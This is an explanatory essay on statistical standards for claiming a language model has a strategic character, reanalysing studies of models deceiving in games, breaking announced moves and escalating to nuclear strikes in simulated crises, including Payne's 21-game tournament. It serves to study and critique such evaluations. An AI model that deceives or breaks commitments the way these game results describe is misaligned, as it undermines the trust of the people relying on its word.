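# How many episodes are needed before claiming that a language model has a strategic character

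## What it means to say that a model has a strategic character

Large language models can play strategy games against each other. A program describes the position in words, each model replies with a message or a move, and the program carries out the moves. Researchers and journalists run such games to see how models bargain, bluff, cooperate and threaten, and many end by giving each model a character. In *AI Diplomacy*, which the online publication Every launched in June 2025, language models took all seven seats in Diplomacy, a board game whose players negotiate in private and then order their armies in secret. The project's builder wrote that watching OpenAI's o3 scheme, and Anthropic's Claude "stubbornly opt for peace over victory", had shown new layers of their personalities. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, summed up the French company Mistral's model as "Doctor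 Strangelove". Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, wrote of a "calculated hawk" after 21 simulated nuclear crises.

A sentence like "o3 is a schemer" may only summarize how o3 played in some observed games, or it may also predict that o3 will scheme in other settings, such as a negotiation over a supply contract. Most readers take it as a prediction, but the games often support little more than the summary.

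### Episodes, seeds, harnesses and setups

An *episode* is one complete play of a game or simulation. A ten-round game counts as one episode, not ten, because what a player does in later rounds depends on earlier ones.

A *seed* is one independent rerun of the same setup, differing from other reruns only by chance. The word comes from the number that starts a random-number generator, but a rerun counts as a seed even if no such number can be set. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) put eleven models through thirty games of a battle royale, a last-one-standing shooting game, and let each model edit two files of notes between games. The games count as thirty episodes but not as thirty seeds, because the notes carried over from each game to the next.

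The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it the rules and the game state, stores its memory and reads its moves. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical harness, which turns the state of a 3D game world into text, reads the model's reply and passes the actions to the game engine. It also cuts off the end of long messages without notifying the sender, so the other players may never see a warning placed there.

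A *setup* is the fixed combination of game, scenario, prompt, harness and opponents in which episodes run. Changing even one sentence of the prompt creates a different setup. A *strategic trait* is a tendency in strategic behaviour, such as bluffing or escalating, that distinguishes a model and persists across setups. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses "strategic personalities" to mean the whole profile of dispositions that training has given a model. It is safer to take one behaviour at a time, because a label such as "cooperative" may describe a model's behaviour in one family of games without predicting it in another. In Affonso's data, models that cooperated about 70% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, demanded no less than other models in bargaining games.

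### Four claims of rising strength

The game *Four Bridges* is useful for separating the things a character label can mean. Four players choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth more to a player who does not have to share it, and a player who chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one player knows which room is which. Casey and colleagues gave each of eight models this informed role in 49 runs, against the same mix of opponents. They counted a run as deceptive if the model lured others towards the death room, misled them, bluffed or kept quiet.

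The weakest claim is a report of what happened in these games, such as that GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in three of its 49 runs. This requires a full log and a stated rule for labelling behaviour, but no statistics. The labels can still be wrong. Three human annotators checked 24 runs and, on average, agreed with the automatic labels 91% of the time on whether a run was honest, deceptive or mixed. Disagreement of that size matters a good deal when the rate is as low as Terra's 6%, though it would hardly matter at 90%.

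Press coverage often describes what happened in one run but sounds like a claim about the model in general. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, covered five simulated towns built by the company Emergence AI, four of which each used a single model for all inhabitants. Grok's town recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days, and Claude's recorded no crimes. Emergence AI states in *Emergence World* that it ran each configuration several times, that the numbers varied although the broad pattern held, and that the published figures come from one representative run. So 183 is the number of crimes in one episode, not Grok's crime rate, even in that town.

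A claim about how often a model behaves a certain way in this setup requires independent seeds, a count of every episode run rather than just the memorable ones, and a margin of error. Casey and colleagues report that Terra deceived in 6% of its runs, with a 95% interval from 2% to 17%. A claim that two models differ in this setup requires the same evidence for both, and both must have faced the same prompt, harness and opponents. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90% of its runs against the same opponents as Terra, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 84 points with 49 runs each. Claims about such rates and differences are *fixed-setup claims*.

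"Sol is a deceiver" goes further, because it is a *general claim* that the behaviour would also appear in setups that nobody tested. More episodes of the same game cannot establish it. Casey and colleagues reran the game with only one change, telling all four players that one of them knew the death room. Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0%. Terra's also fell to 0%, which eliminated the 84-point difference between them. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived at high rates, which makes a general claim about those two more credible, although the evidence comes from one game and a few wordings of its prompt.

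Results from other games also suggest that this step is necessary. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models publicly announce a move and then choose one in six classic games, and counted how often they broke their announcements. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 62% of them, GPT-5.2 between 15% and 97%, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10% and 99%. They conclude that deception is not a fixed trait of a model. Fitoussi found that changing a single word could shift behaviour nearly as much. When asked whether to destroy a missile battery at the cost of 1,000 enemy civilians, Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 0 of 32 cases when the civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so the tendency cannot be attributed to Claude models in general.

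In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran three versions of a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. In two versions, the models found a way out of the crisis. They launched nuclear strikes only in the third, which gave one side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that objectives rather than dispositions may drive escalation in such games, but they concede that a few runs of each version are not enough to settle the question.

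In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) states as a general rule that a stronger claim needs all the evidence a weaker one needs, and more. A general claim about how a model behaves therefore needs a well-measured rate of that behaviour to generalise from.

### Skill and style

Words like "hawk", "schemer" and "honest" describe a model's style, meaning how it plays. Winning is a measure of skill, but because games record wins automatically, people may be tempted to infer style from them.

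In Liang's battle royale, GPT 5.4 killed 38 opponents, more than any other model, but won only two of thirty games, while Grok 4.1 Fast won thirteen. Judging aggression by wins would have identified the wrong model as the most aggressive. In *Four Bridges*, the informed player ended up alone in a food room in 91% of all runs, and whether it had lied or told the truth made little difference, so the outcome is a poor measure of its honesty. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) reports that across 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection, deception rose under social pressure but rarely improved the chance of winning.

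Even a large tournament cannot establish a model's strategic character if it measures something else. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) ranked models by 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team must deceive a good one. GPT-6 Astra rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, a gap that predicts it would win about 92% of their games. This is good evidence of how well Astra lies when the rules assign it a deceptive role, but it does not show whether Astra is inclined to lie when nobody has asked it to.

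Counting behaviour directly is better, but the counts can still be misread. In the Diner's Dilemma, one of Shi and colleagues' games, friends split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Llama and GPT-5.2 broke their announcements almost equally often. GPT-5.2's players nearly always ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 points each, while Llama's players announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. Both models count as promise-breakers, but only GPT-5.2 was exploiting anybody. A low crime count can also result from incompetence. GPT-5-mini's town in the Emergence simulations recorded just two crimes, but it lasted only seven days because its inhabitants neglected to keep themselves alive.

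### Why episodes differ so much

A language model picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce a threat in one run and an offer in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even when the "temperature", the setting that controls this randomness, was zero. According to *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), one cause is that a model's output can depend on which other requests the hardware processes in the same batch.

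Games then magnify small differences. A friendly first message can win an ally who shields the player from an attack, and ten moves later the game can look very different from a run without that message. Some early moves can't be undone. In the simulated towns described in the research paper *Emergence World* (2026), for example, the inhabitants can vote to permanently delete one of the others. The model and its opponents also react to each other. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and 6% of them in the second, after it had seen the first round's outcome.

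Earlier work found that about five reruns are enough to steady a model's score on question-answering tests. Mammadli and colleagues used five one-round games and found that the share of model pairs a statistical test could tell apart levelled off at about 150 seeds. The comparison is rough, because steadying a score and telling two models apart are different tasks, but it clearly suggests that games need more runs.

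Most published experiments run far fewer than 150 episodes, in large part because of the expense. Liang's thirty games cost $482, or about $16 each. Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games and the software to run them. Episodes can also take a long time, and one episode of the Emergence simulation can last fifteen days. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) based its betrayal rates on eight games per model, and for three of the four models the rates varied widely from game to game.

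### What seven bluffs in ten episodes can tell

If a model bluffs in 7 of 10 independent episodes, and each episode scores 1 for a bluff and 0 otherwise, the mean score is 0.7. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the scores from the mean. Seven scores are 0.3 above the mean and three are 0.7 below it, so the variance is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Its square root, about 0.46, is the standard deviation, which describes how much single episodes differ from each other.

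The relevant figure for the claim is the *standard error*, which measures how much the average would vary if someone repeated the set of ten episodes many times. It is the square root of the variance divided by the number of episodes, which here is √(0.21 / 10) = 0.145, or about 14 percentage points. Four times as many episodes would halve it. People confuse the standard error with the standard deviation, and *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) cautions that the ± values in its tables are standard deviations across trials, not the standard error of the mean.

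A *95% confidence interval* runs from about two standard errors (1.96) below the average to two above it, here from 42% to 98%. If many researchers each built an interval this way from their own episodes, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. This method is crude for so few episodes, and the Wilson interval, a refinement that Casey and colleagues use, gives 40% to 89%. Under either interval, the true rate could be below one half. A model that bluffs exactly half the time will bluff in seven or more of ten episodes about 17% of the time, so someone who tests six such models would find about one "bluffer" on average.

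### What a score consists of

An observed score is the sum of four parts, measured from the average over all the models and setups in the comparison:

observed score = model + setup + interaction of model and setup + chance

A model's behavior in an episode can be divided into four parts. The model part is what the model does more or less than other models across games and prompts. The setup part is how a game or prompt changes the behavior of every model. The interaction is how a setup changes one model's behavior differently from the others', and chance is the variation between seeds when the model and setup stay the same.

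The rates for Sol and Terra show how large these parts can be. Under the original prompt, Sol deceived in 90% of its runs and Terra in 6%. Under the altered prompt, both rates were 0%. The average of the four rates is 24%. Sol's average is 45%, which is 21 points higher, and the original prompt's average is 48%, which is 24 points higher. If the effects of model and setup simply added up, Sol would have deceived in 24 + 21 + 24 = 69% of its runs under the original prompt. The 21 points between that and the actual 90% are interaction, plus or minus about three points due to chance. Someone who had seen only the results from the original prompt would have attributed the whole gap between the two models to their characters.

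An interaction between model and game can reverse the ranking of two models. In Shi and colleagues' Weakest Link game, GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its announcements and Claude broke none. In their Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude broke 62% and GPT-5.2 about 29% (calculated from their figures). Each model played with four copies of itself, so some of this may come from who the other players were rather than from the model itself. Alex Duffy, who built AI Diplomacy, described the same kind of interaction from experience in an online comment, saying that the harness "dramatically impacts" how models behave and that each model handles it differently.

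Running more seeds averages out only the chance part of a result. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), repeated outputs for one task estimate sampling variability, while new games test broader variation. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of games that mix cooperation with conflict, uses fifty episodes for each pairing of model and opponent, and the standard error of its behaviour rates drops below one percentage point after about thirty. This measures the model's behaviour in that pairing very well, but still combines the effects of model, setup and interaction in one number. A thousand more runs of *Four Bridges* under the original prompt would have fixed Sol's 90% to within about two points without revealing the 0%.

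## Checking a published claim: three "personalities" from 21 simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published his study of simulated nuclear crises in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played national leaders. Payne attributed a strategic character to each model, and the press repeated all three descriptions. He also published most of the counts behind them, so readers can check how well the games support them.

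### How the games worked

Each game set State Alpha, always the aggressor, against State Beta. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Counting each side of a game as one seat, each model filled 14 seats, 12 against the other models and two in the game against its copy.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. They picked actions from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on population centres. Payne scored these from −95 to 1000, but the models saw only the descriptions. Nuclear signalling started at 125, the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic strikes (strikes on cities) at 850, while all-out war scored 1000. The side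 whose action scored higher gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a five-point lead in territory won the game outright.

Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the player whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

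The 21 games used seven scenarios. Three scenarios, played in nine games, had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. They were a test of an alliance and two versions of a rising power challenging an established one. The other four, played in twelve games, ended at a fixed turn between 12 and 20. They were a race for minerals, a feared first strike, a threat to a regime's survival and a standoff over a territory.

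### The three labels

Payne calls Claude "A Calculating Hawk". It won all six of its open-ended games against the other models, and it threatened strategic strikes in 9 of its 14 seats but never started an all-out war. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but usually exceeded them at higher levels. Payne interprets this as building trust in order to exploit it.

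GPT-5.2 was labeled "Jekyll and Hyde". It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 in the open-ended games to 900 in those with a deadline.

Gemini, "The Madman", was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, doing so by the fourth turn of a first-strike game. Its actions matched its signals only half the time, and it described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait".

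The paper introduces these labels with a warning that the personalities "proved highly context-dependent", and it acknowledges that 21 games cannot give robust statistical confidence for every finding. The labels also overlap. Payne calls GPT-5.2 under a deadline a "calculated hawk", although Claude is the model labelled a hawk.

The coverage left out most of these cautions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) called Claude the most successful model, with a 67% win rate, but did not mention that it had played twelve games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* presented the three styles as established and reported that no model had voluntarily chosen all-out war, although Payne had written on his blog, in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), that one had deliberately done so once. King's College London's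 *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) called the deadline effect one of the most policy-relevant findings but gave no margin of error. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) rightly judged the paper more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it.

### Testing the win records

The usual standard error doesn't work for a perfect record. If Claude wins six out of six, the variance of its scores is zero, and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. An *exact interval* instead contains the true win rates that could plausibly have produced the record. A model with a true win rate of 54% wins six games in a row with probability 0.54⁶, or about 2.5%, and lower rates make such a run even less likely. The 95% interval therefore extends from 54% to 100%, so Claude's record is compatible with a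 model that wins only slightly more than half of such games.

Claude won eight of its twelve games overall, the 67% that Axios reported, and the same method gives an interval from 35% to 90% for that win rate. The three models' totals of eight, six and four wins are about as uneven as three equally good players would typically produce.

The claim that deadlines changed the results can be tested by comparing Claude's 6–0 record without deadlines to its 2–4 record with them. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if deadlines made no difference. There are 495 ways to choose which four of Claude's twelve games are the losses. In 15 of them, all four losses fall among the six deadline games. In another 15, all four fall among the six open-ended games, which is an equally uneven split. The probability is therefore 30/495, or about 0.06.

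This number is a *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05, but that threshold is arbitrary, and 0.06 is still weak evidence of an effect.

GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. There are 924 ways to distribute six wins among twelve games. In 28 of them, all six wins fall in the deadline games, and another 28 are equally lopsided in the other direction. The p-value is therefore 56/924, again about 0.06.

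These two results look like separate pieces of evidence, but they partly count the same games. Payne's results by pair show the overlap:

| Pair (wins of the first model – wins of the second) | Open-ended | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude – Gemini | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| Claude – GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 |
| Gemini – GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 |

Claude's record against Gemini hardly changed. Its "collapse" under deadlines comes almost entirely from three losses to GPT-5.2, which are also half of GPT-5.2's deadline wins. We can't tell from the win records alone whether Claude got worse or GPT-5.2 got better. GPT-5.2 seems to be the one that changed, because its average action rose from 78 to 200 while Claude's only rose from 187 to 198.

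With so few games, a single result can matter a lot. In the results table, GPT-5.2 wins all three of its deadline games against Claude, but an appendix footnote lists Claude as the winner of one of them, a standoff game. If the footnote is correct, Claude's deadline record is 3–3 and its p-value rises from 0.06 to 0.18. Payne published his code and results, so anyone can check which is right.

Payne recorded 90 data fields on each turn and described the characters after seeing the games, without announcing the comparisons in advance. With so many possible patterns, some will look striking by chance, so a p-value of 0.06 is weaker evidence than it would be if he had predicted the pattern.

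Tactical nuclear use is a better test of "Jekyll and Hyde" than winning. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended seats and in all eight of its deadline seats. There are 2,002 ways to choose the five seats without nuclear use from fourteen, and only 6 put all five among the open-ended seats. No split in the other direction is as unlikely, so the p-value is 6/2,002, or 0.003. Two of the open-ended seats belong to the same game, in which GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went above 125. Counting that game once raises the p-value to 0.007. GPT-5.2 very probably did behave differently in the two groups of games, but it is harder to say whether the deadline caused the difference.

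### Testing the threats and the "red line"

Claude's label also rests on its strategic threats, which it made in 9 of 14 seats, against 4 of 14 for Gemini. If the two models were equally prone to threaten, Claude would hold nine or more of the 13 seats with threats about 6.4% of the time. Including equally lopsided results in Gemini's favour doubles this, giving a p-value of 0.13. GPT-5.2 made strategic threats in five seats, and comparing it with Claude gives a p-value of 0.26. The models differed less in their use of tactical weapons, with 12 seats for Claude, 11 for Gemini and 9 for GPT-5.2. These counts don't establish that Claude is the most hawkish of the three, though it may well be.

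Payne also credits Claude with a "bright red line" against total war, because it never started one in 14 seats. But a model that started an all-out war in 10% of its seats would still have about a 23% chance of starting none in 14 (0.9¹⁴). At a true rate of 20%, that chance falls to about 4%. The record therefore rules out high rates but is compatible with any rate up to nearly 20%. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war either, so the record does not set Claude apart from it.

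Gemini chose all-out war in one of its 14 seats, which gives an exact interval of 0.2% to 34% for the rate. If all three models were equally inclined to choose all-out war, a single such choice would come from Gemini one time in three. It is correct to report that Gemini chose all-out war in one game, but that is not enough evidence to attribute a character to it.

### What else differed between the games

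Even a tiny p-value doesn't show why two groups of games differ. Payne's design has several *confounds*, which are things that vary together with the supposed cause and could produce the same result.

Deadlines never varied independently of the scenario. Every game about a feared first strike had a deadline, for example, and no game about an alliance did. The scenarios also came with different instructions. Models read that "success requires decisive nuclear action" in the first-strike scenario and that "all options must be considered" in the regime scenario. In the standoff, the model playing State Alpha read that it had to rely on nuclear deterrence. Such instructions may lead models to escalate with or without a deadline.

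Payne admits in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios' content, but he argues that time pressure is the better explanation because the models behaved consistently across scenarios. The race for minerals gives his argument some support. Its instructions set a 15-turn deadline and did not mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 used them in both of its games there. But that is only two games, and the instructions also said that the winner would take everything. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline explains the behavior.

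GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents in the deadline games. It played Claude in three of its four open-ended games but only three of its eight deadline games, and Gemini in the rest. Gemini won fewer games than Claude overall, so GPT-5.2 may have improved partly because it played the easier opponent more often. This cannot be the full explanation, since GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three deadline games against it. However, with only three games in each group, Fisher's test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10.

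The accidents distort the record of extreme actions. Payne's table of nuclear escalation shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out war in two of its 14 seats (14%). In one it had chosen a final warning (950) and in the other an expanded campaign of tactical strikes (725), and accidents raised both to 1000. Payne states this several times, yet he also argues that Claude's ceiling must be learned because "both Gemini and GPT proved willing to reach 1000". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out the contradiction. It adds that accidents could only make actions more aggressive, and that each model's totals include these accidental escalations.

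Claude could easily have had such an accident too. According to Payne, it reached exactly 850 ten times, and from there an accident of two or three steps leads to all-out war. If each action had a 10% chance of an accident, and accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, ten actions at 850 would lead to at least one accidental war about half the time. Claude's clean record in the table is therefore partly luck. A count meant to describe a model should use the action the model chose, before the program altered it.

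The accidents may have helped GPT-5.2 to two of its six deadline wins. Both of its accidental wars came on the last turn of games in which, Payne writes, Gemini was "annihilated", and higher actions gained more territory.

The "Madman" label has a separate problem, which is that a model that played State Beta unpredictably was following its instructions. The instructions described Beta's leader as "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado", and State Alpha's leader as cautious and deliberative.

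Several of Payne's quotations show this influence. He reports that the models' descriptions of each other, including "erratic" for Gemini, "emerged organically". But the briefing for State Alpha had already described Beta's leader as "erratic", prone to dramatic escalation and "dangerously high" in risk tolerance. GPT-5.2's assessment of Gemini repeats these words and attributes them to the opponent's "leadership profile". One passage that Payne quotes to illustrate Gemini's use of unpredictability comes from Claude, which was playing Beta against a copy of itself. His footnote to that passage mentions the briefing.

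How much this matters depends on how often Gemini played Beta. According to the appendix, every model played both sides in multiple games and the characters persisted on either side, but it doesn't report how often each model played each side or break down the results by side. Payne found that Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. If Gemini played Beta more often than the others, some of that difference comes from the role. Comparing only the turns Gemini and Claude played as Alpha would remove this problem.

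### The best-supported difference between the models

The models differed most clearly in how often they did what they announced. Payne counts an action as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points of each other. Claude's actions matched its signals on 71.7% of turns, GPT-5.2's on 75.3% and Gemini's on 50.0%.

Claude took roughly 190 turns and Gemini roughly 180. If the turns were independent, the standard error of the 22-point gap between the models would be about 5 points, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But turns in the same game depend on each other, so the real standard error is larger.

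A more cautious calculation treats each seat as one observation and compares the models' averages over 14 match rates each. The standard error of the difference is the standard deviation of the match rates multiplied by √(1/14 + 1/14), or 0.38. The 22-point gap stays significant at the conventional level only if that standard deviation is below about 28 points. Payne does not print the rates for each game, but rates spread evenly between 25% and 95% would have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the gap would probably stay significant.

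Accidents cannot explain the gap either, although they may affect it. In GPT-5.2's regime-survival game, the model both signalled and chose 725, but the paper lists the action as 1000 and presents the turn as a surprise strike. If the match rates contain the same error, they are too low for any model that had many accidents. But accidents only raise actions, and Gemini also acted *below* its signals on 25.8% of turns, compared with 10.5% for Claude and 14.8% for GPT-5.2.

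The 50-point rule also makes models that stay at low levels look more honest. Conventional actions are mostly 10 points apart, so an action can be several steps from the signal and still count as a match. Most nuclear actions are between 75 and 150 points apart, so a miss of one step usually counts as a mismatch. This affects GPT-5.2 in particular, because about 80 of its roughly 280 actions come from its 40-turn game against itself, which never went above 125. The comparison between Claude and Gemini is fairer because their average actions were similar.

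The same rule weakens the evidence that Claude was "calculating". Its match rate fell from 84% for actions below 200 to 27% for actions between 200 and 500, but any model's rate would tend to fall in that higher range. Payne also sorts the turns by action rather than by signal. Many of a model's highest actions will exceed their signals even if the model deviates at random, just as the hottest days of a year tend to be hotter than their forecasts. He reports this breakdown only for Claude, so readers can't compare it with the other models' results.

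If the published results record the scenario, the opponent, the side, the signal and the action chosen before any accident for every seat, a reanalysis by game could improve on these comparisons without running another game. It would count mismatches between signal and action in steps rather than points, calculate one rate per seat, and compare models that played the same side in the same scenario. This would support a fixed-setup claim about how often each model departed from its announcements in Payne's game. Such a claim might be that Gemini kept to its signals less often than Claude. The reanalysis would not justify the label "madman", which also implies recklessness, because the main evidence for recklessness is one deliberate war.

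Payne offers one argument that the characters extend beyond this game. He sees strong parallels with his earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which previous models from the same three companies also played in distinct styles.

### Whether the models or the game caused the escalation

Every difference discussed so far is between models or between scenarios within one game. Payne's most widely reported finding, that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, covers all the models together. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, challenged the idea that this result reflects the models' disposition.

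In League and Dawson's border-crisis games, players launched nuclear strikes only in the version that assigned one side a goal. In the other two versions, where players set their own agendas, they carried out some nuclear demonstrations in the first but none in the second, even though the second gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons that shifted the balance in its favour.

League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives shaped the models' behavior. Payne tentatively attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to its training on human feedback, though he concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. Panda and Reddie instead point to the texts that models learn from, which contain far more theories of threats and deterrence than accounts of de-escalation.

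League and Dawson concede that their few runs cannot settle the cause. With three runs of each version, even strikes in every run of one version and none of another would give a p-value of 0.10. More runs of the same three versions would strengthen the evidence for such a contrast but would not explain why the results differ from Payne's. Payne's models chose from a menu of actions, whereas League and Dawson's wrote their moves freely, and League and Dawson say they do not know which change mattered.

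The game itself may have caused some of the escalation. Under Payne's scoring rule, the higher action gained territory, so escalating could help a model win. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which may reflect an aversion to conceding or a sensible response to a game in which conceding loses ground.

This challenge affects some of Payne's claims more than others. His three models played under the same rules, so if the rules made every model more aggressive, the differences between the models would remain. In the four-part score, that effect would belong to the setup. The personality labels would be harder to defend if the models reacted differently to goals and rules, because the differences would then be interactions that another game might not reproduce. GPT-5.2's behavior changed between the two groups of scenarios, which makes this a real possibility.

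League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of one model. Some runs would assign the players a goal and others would leave the goal to them. Within each group, some runs would use a menu of moves and others free-form moves. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. Three hundred would put 75 games in each of the four combinations, and each combination would then have more than three times as many games as Payne's entire tournament. The experiment could show what makes that model escalate. Because it tests only one model, it could not show whether Claude is more hawkish than Gemini, and League and Dawson leave comparisons between models to a later, larger study.

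## Calculating the number of episodes for a rate or a comparison

Payne's 21 games contain 329 turns, and a standard error based on 329 observations is much smaller than one based on 21. Neither count is quite right, because turns from the same game tend to resemble each other. A second turn from the same game adds some information, but less than a turn from a new game would.

### Turns in the same game

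The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance between turns that comes from differences between games. If the ICC is 0, turns from the same game are no more alike than turns from different games. If it is 1, all turns in a game have the same score, so one turn per game would have been enough.

Survey statisticians use the ICC to calculate a *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 work by Kish. If each game has m turns:

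design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would carry the same information. Payne's 329 turns come from games averaging 15.7 turns each. Payne does not report an ICC, but if it were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 14.7 × 0.3 = 5.4, and the 329 turns would be equivalent to about 61 independent turns. An ICC of 0.1 would give about 133, and an ICC of 0.5 about 39.

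Making the games longer barely helps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that a group of dependent observations, however large, is equivalent to at most 1/ICC independent ones. With an ICC of 0.3, one game is equivalent to at most 3.3 independent turns, and 21 games to at most 70, even if each game lasts a thousand turns.

Whole episodes can depend on each other too, for instance when several share a scenario. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect then gives the *effective number of episodes*. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in artificial worlds, a DeepSeek agent attempted each of 80 worlds three times. The ICC between attempts at the same world was 0.66, so the design effect was 2.32 and the 240 episodes gave as much information as about 103 independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), each of 120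 prompts received 20 answers. The ICC was 0.258, so the effective number of answers was 407 rather than 2,400.

These reductions apply to claims about worlds or prompts in general. For a claim about one fixed scenario, each rerun uses an independent seed and counts as a full episode.

### Clustered standard errors

Anyone who has the turn-by-turn data doesn't need to guess the ICC. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which directly measure the resemblance within each group, or cluster.

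Suppose a model plays four games of ten turns each and bluffs on nine, eight, two and one of the turns. That makes 20 bluffs in 40 turns, or 50%. If the turns were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points. The clustered standard error is based on how far each game's bluffs are from the five that a 50% rate would produce. These differences are +4, +3, −3 and −4, and their squares add up to 50, so the clustered standard error is √50 / 40, or 17.7 points. The 40 turns therefore carry as much information as eight independent ones.

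The correction can matter just as much in real data. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three standard tests. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, which asks a few questions per passage.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters, which is a problem for experiments that use only a few games. The formula estimates the variation between games from the games in the experiment, and four games give a very poor estimate. The resulting standard error is usually too small, so chance differences look significant too often.

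MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, reject the common rule that 50 clusters are enough, because 20 can be fairly reliable in good conditions and 200 can be too few in bad ones. The worst cases have one cluster that is much larger than the rest. In simulations they cite, one of 201 clusters held half of all observations, and tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of nearly 50%. Payne's data have a milder form of this problem because GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns.

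Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the *t distribution* partly corrects for the small number of clusters. The multiplier is 2.09 for 21 games, 2.57 for six and 3.18 for four. MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend the *wild cluster bootstrap*. This method simulates many datasets by choosing clusters at random and flipping the sign of every deviation in them, then checks how often chance alone produces a result as large as the real one.

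For most game experiments, it is simpler to calculate one number per game and treat the games as the observations. The four games above have bluff rates of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. Their mean is 50% and its standard error is 20 points, so the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 65 points. That covers every possible rate, so we learn almost nothing about how often the model bluffs from four games that differ this much. Treating the 40 turns as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of 35% to 65%.

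### Sample sizes for rates and differences

Once each episode counts as one observation, the number needed for a rate follows from the standard error. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, one needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The rate is unknown beforehand, so the safest assumption is 50%, which requires the most episodes. A margin of 10 points then requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 episodes, and a margin of 5 points requires four times as many.

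Comparing two models requires two more choices. The *significance level* is the threshold for the p-value, usually 5%. The *power* is how often the test should detect a difference of a given size if it exists, usually 80%. With these values, and p̄ as the average of the two rates, the number of episodes per model is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB))]² / (pA − pB)²

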